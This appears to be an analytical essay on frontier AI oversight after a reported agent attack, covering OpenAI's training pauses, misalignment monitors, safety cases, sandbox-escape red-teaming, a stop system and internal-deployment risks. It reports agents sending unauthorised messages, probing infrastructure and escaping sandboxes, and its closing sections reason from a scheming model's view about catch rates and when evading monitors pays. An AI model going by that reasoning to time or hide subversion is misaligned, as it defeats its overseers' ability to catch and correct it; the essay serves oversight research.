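Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused the use of its most advanced models in research computing clusters for work that could run code or use tools with internet access. It then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. The company has also been changing its training rewards to give credit to a model that recognises a broken task, asks for clarification or stops safely. This addresses a cause of the July attack that more monitoring would not remove.

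OpenAI now looks for misconduct during training as well as after it. According to Head Topics' *OpenAIがAIの安全性測定方法を解説*, the company tracks how often its monitors flag misaligned behaviour at each step of reinforcement learning. This tracking would have shown an increase during the run that contributed to the July attack, in which unauthorised messages and attempts to probe the infrastructure both became more common as training went on.

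On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. A *safety case* is a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and accepts that it will be hard to make such arguments as rigorous for AI. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the contents:

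- people and AI agents check the training tasks
- developers keep transcripts in storage that nobody can later edit
- a live monitor looks for misaligned actions, alerts someone on call and automatically pauses the run
- automated scorers do not see a model's written reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide things from monitors that read it

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or public deployment.

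Before training resumed on 1 October, OpenAI cut its training environments off from the internet and had teams of its own agents try to break out of them. The agents found previously unknown weaknesses that let them escape sandboxes and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these. It reported no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether a more difficult route exists.

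In a pilot review earlier in the year, two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found another weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but that the two organisations had not verified the fixes. A company that requires monitoring for all tool use could therefore still catch a smaller share of harmful actions than it believes.

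OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system for stopping AI workloads, on November 9, according to its *Safety* news page. IT之家 reports that the system can stop a research model from producing further output within 35 seconds of a stop command, without relying on each project to build its own off switch. Those 35 seconds are only the last part of the response delay, so if the monitors take 30 minutes to raise an alert and staff take another 30 to judge it, the whole delay is still about an hour.

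OpenAI has also agreed to let four outside organisations examine its work. One of them, METR, will assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their overseers, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such subversion. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but objects that they will not get the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. Anthropic has chosen the consulting firm Accenture as its first evaluator with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies already do business together, which weakens the evaluator's independence.

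Governments are also looking at the stages before deployment. In October, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) noted that risks were now emerging during development and that several existing practices had not kept up.

### Internal deployment as a separate stage

Premise 5 compares training with release, but companies often use a model internally before releasing it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, treats this internal use as a separate stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containing models in sandboxes. Internal deployment requires alignment tests and close monitoring, and public deployment requires protection against misuse and misalignment on a large scale.

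Containment is much harder once a model has real work to do. OpenAI's employees can give an internal model access to the wider internet, and also to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, which a customer's agent would rarely have. An agent inside the company may also help to write monitoring software or prepare the training of a successor. A scheming model that cares about its successors might find better opportunities there than with customers, in which case it would have little reason to wait for release.

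Companies appear to monitor this stage heavily. Before July, OpenAI was already checking a significant majority of its internal coding agents' use, and Anthropic uses between 6% and 12% of its computing resources for safety monitoring, depending on the task. Companies control the whole system and can inspect their own transcripts without asking a customer. However, Anthropic reviewed only a 0.2% sample of some of its internal traffic, so some traffic can be lightly monitored even when the average is high.

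The people who use an internal model can also be slow to suspect it. They rely on it for their own research and may give it new permissions to save time. No outside customers can complain about odd behaviour, and outsiders may never hear of a failure unless the model breaks into someone else's system. OpenAI learned only through employees' use that its long-running research model behaved in ways its tests had missed, and it chose to publish what had happened.

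Internal use can reveal problems to overseers before a model reaches millions of people. But it offers less reassurance about a scheming model, which could behave well with employees as easily as in tests. One claim Apollo will assess is that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Flagged transcripts can disprove that claim, but to support it, Apollo would also need evidence that the monitors would have flagged a real attempt.

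According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI used its GPT-6.2 models internally under controls similar to those for public use. Such controls may be too weak for internal use. A monitor that catches 99% of harmful actions could be adequate for an agent that can damage one customer's files, but inadequate for an agent that can change the monitor's code.

### What a model could infer about later oversight

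A scheming model would have to judge future oversight from what it knows, much of which comes from text written before its training ended. A model whose training text ended in June 2026 would not know about the rules OpenAI announced that August, even if it were working under them. A later model could learn about the rules, the searches of old records and the pauses in training.

From this history, a model could reasonably expect developers to respond to incidents with more monitoring, which gives it less reason to delay a harmful action. Under the inspection threshold, if a model would lose 1 unit when caught, a harmful action is worthwhile at a 50% catch rate only if it gains more than 1 unit. At a 90% catch rate, the action has to gain more than 9. A model that expected oversight to improve this much would have reason to wait only if it also expected much better opportunities. It might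 well expect them, since companies keep giving their agents more work and wider permissions.

There are also public reasons to expect oversight to weaken. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Thezvi expects such monitors to have little value where it matters most, either now or soon. Outside access to the companies is mostly voluntary, and the requirement for safety cases is still a proposal. Competition could also lead a company to shorten the next pause.

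A model can't easily verify whether a company does what it announces. A developer could overstate a monitor's coverage or keep an effective monitor secret. A model also couldn't safely assume that an incident went unnoticed just because no company had reported it. OpenAI's employees knew about the agents on the German wiki for weeks before the public did.
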